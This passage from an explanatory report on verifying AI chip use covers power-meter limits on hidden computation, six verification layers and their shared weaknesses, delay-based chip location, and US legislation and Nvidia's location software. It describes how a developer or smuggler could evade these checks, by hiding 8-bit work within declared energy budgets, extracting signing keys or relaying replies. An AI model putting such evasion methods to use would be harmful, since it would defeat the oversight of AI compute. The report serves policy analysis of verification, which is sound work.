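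Suppose the developer declares 16-bit work that takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The agency has to allow for 2.19 picojoules per operation, but the work may need only 1.10, and the difference can power hidden 8-bit work. The chip's idle power adds another 41.2 watts of uncertainty. At 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the hidden work, as a fraction of the chip's 16-bit capacity, could be as much as

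$$\frac{0.42\times(2.19-1.10)}{0.51}+\frac{41.2}{0.51\times312}\approx0.90+0.26=1.16$$

The chip would have time for this, because it is free for 58% of the period and runs 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work. So power measurements alone can't rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have if it had spent the whole period on 16-bit work.

This is a worst case, because the group measured the hidden work that uses the least energy, multiplying zeros, which no useful program would do. They constructed a schedule that matched the energy of honest work and hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 of capacity. The power meter is therefore much more useful when combined with recomputation.

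### Six layers and what they share

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. They expect that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, and that if one layer failed, the others would catch a violation.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip's record of its own work | A dishonest supplier or a stolen key |
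| Network taps | Data passing between chips | An untapped cable, an altered tap or a compromised trusted cluster |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Physical effects of the work, plus recomputation | An unmetered supply, an altered sensor or a compromised trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who come forward | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff who answer questions | Accomplices who lie well |
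| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Good secrecy |

The first three layers are less independent than they look. All three rely on protection against tampering, and both taps and power meters rely on trusted clusters to repeat the work. If the developer's government found a way to open one kind of enclosure without leaving a trace, it could defeat every instrument in that kind of enclosure. The personnel layers also share a weakness, since a few people disciplined enough to keep a secret from their colleagues may also lie well in interviews.

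Shared weaknesses matter as much for these layers as they did for groups of sensors. If each layer has a 30% chance of missing a violation, the probability that six independent layers all miss it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three personnel layers, but the two groups were independent of each other, the probability would be 0.3², or 9%. The real figure is probably in between.

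Technical and personnel layers seem to complement each other better. Stealing a key doesn't make a developer's employees less likely to report it, and a developer who has to alter taps, meters and enclosures needs more accomplices, any of whom might talk. Even imperfect instruments can therefore make whistleblowing more likely.

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They expect the technical layers to remain easy to circumvent until engineers make substantial progress, but states could start using the personnel layers with little preparation.

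### Locating a chip from the delay of its reply

Instruments in a declared data centre can't measure chips that are somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Cameras have the same weaknesses here as in a nuclear store, and a developer could also swap a chip for a dummy that looks the same. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips.

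A chip can also give evidence of its location remotely. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if a correct reply arrives after a time *t*, the key is at a distance of at most

$$d\le\frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A correct reply within 2 milliseconds therefore places the key within 300 km. Light in ordinary optical fibre is about a third slower, which would reduce the distance to 200 km, but the agency should use 300 km because an attacker might use a radio link.

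This is an unusually strong guarantee, because the prover can add delay but can't remove it. Suppose a smuggler claims that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur when it is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A relay computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward the random number to the chip, but the signed reply couldn't come back in less than about 17 milliseconds. A landmark that accepts only replies within 10 milliseconds would reject the claim, however good the smuggler's equipment is.

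A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Signing time also weakens the bound. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the reply from even a chip next to the landmark shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km. The agency can't safely subtract the usual signing time, because someone might find a faster way to sign.

### Keeping the key in the chip

Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the signing key can be. It limits the chip's distance only if the key is still inside the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key can send the accelerator to Shenzhen and leave a copy of the key on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which will send fast, correctly signed replies.

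Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem for this method is protecting the private key. They also mention adding a second processor beside existing accelerators to sign the replies. A smuggler who could remove this processor and leave it behind wouldn't need to extract the key, so the agency would need an enclosure that detects its removal. The landmark also has to check which chip replied. Otherwise, one genuine chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer for many that had been moved away.

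How much this matters depends on how hard it is to steal a key. If each chip has its own key and a technician needs a day to extract one, extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would take one technician about 40 working years. That would deter many smugglers. But if a software flaw exposes the keys, or somebody copies them at the factory, a smuggler could get all of them almost at once. Published thefts of keys from server processors show that the agency can't assume keys will be hard to steal.

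### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States wants location checks mainly to enforce its export controls. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the bill doesn't specify how manufacturers should track their chips, and that the delay method had already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100s. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

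The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional committee's press release, the bill would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification for advanced AI chips and study further safeguards. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips. In November, t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026) still described it as a bill.

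Nvidia has developed its own software for locating chips. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company planned it as an optional program that customers would install, starting with its Blackwell chips. It would estimate the chips' location using their attestation features and the communication delay to Nvidia's servers. The program could help honest owners prove where their chips are, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

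In December 2026, Nvidia made its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that AI-focused cloud companies (neoclouds) outside the United States will have to use it so that the Commerce Department can audit the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia will also inspect equipment after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

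Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators. That is a large trial, but it doesn't show how often the tool would detect a moved chip or wrongly report that a chip had moved. For comparison, Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.

Supporters argue that the US export control agency has too few staff to follow chips through shell companies in several countries. Automatic checks could direct inspectors to chips that stop responding. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable location reports could reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries, so manufacturers could keep selling there.

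Opponents worry about who else could use the feature. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies building. Kellerman asks whether other countries can accept chips that the United States could track and perhaps shut down remotely. Measuring a delay doesn't require the power to shut down a chip, and the provisions in the press release don't mention such a power. But a foreign buyer would have to trust that the software only measures the delay.

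Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A company in a restricted country can rent accelerators over the internet from a data centre in a permitted country, and every location report will still be accurate. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access, arguing that foreign data centres could otherwise be used to bypass its restrictions. Enforcing the rule will require evidence about customers and their work, which a landmark server can't provide.
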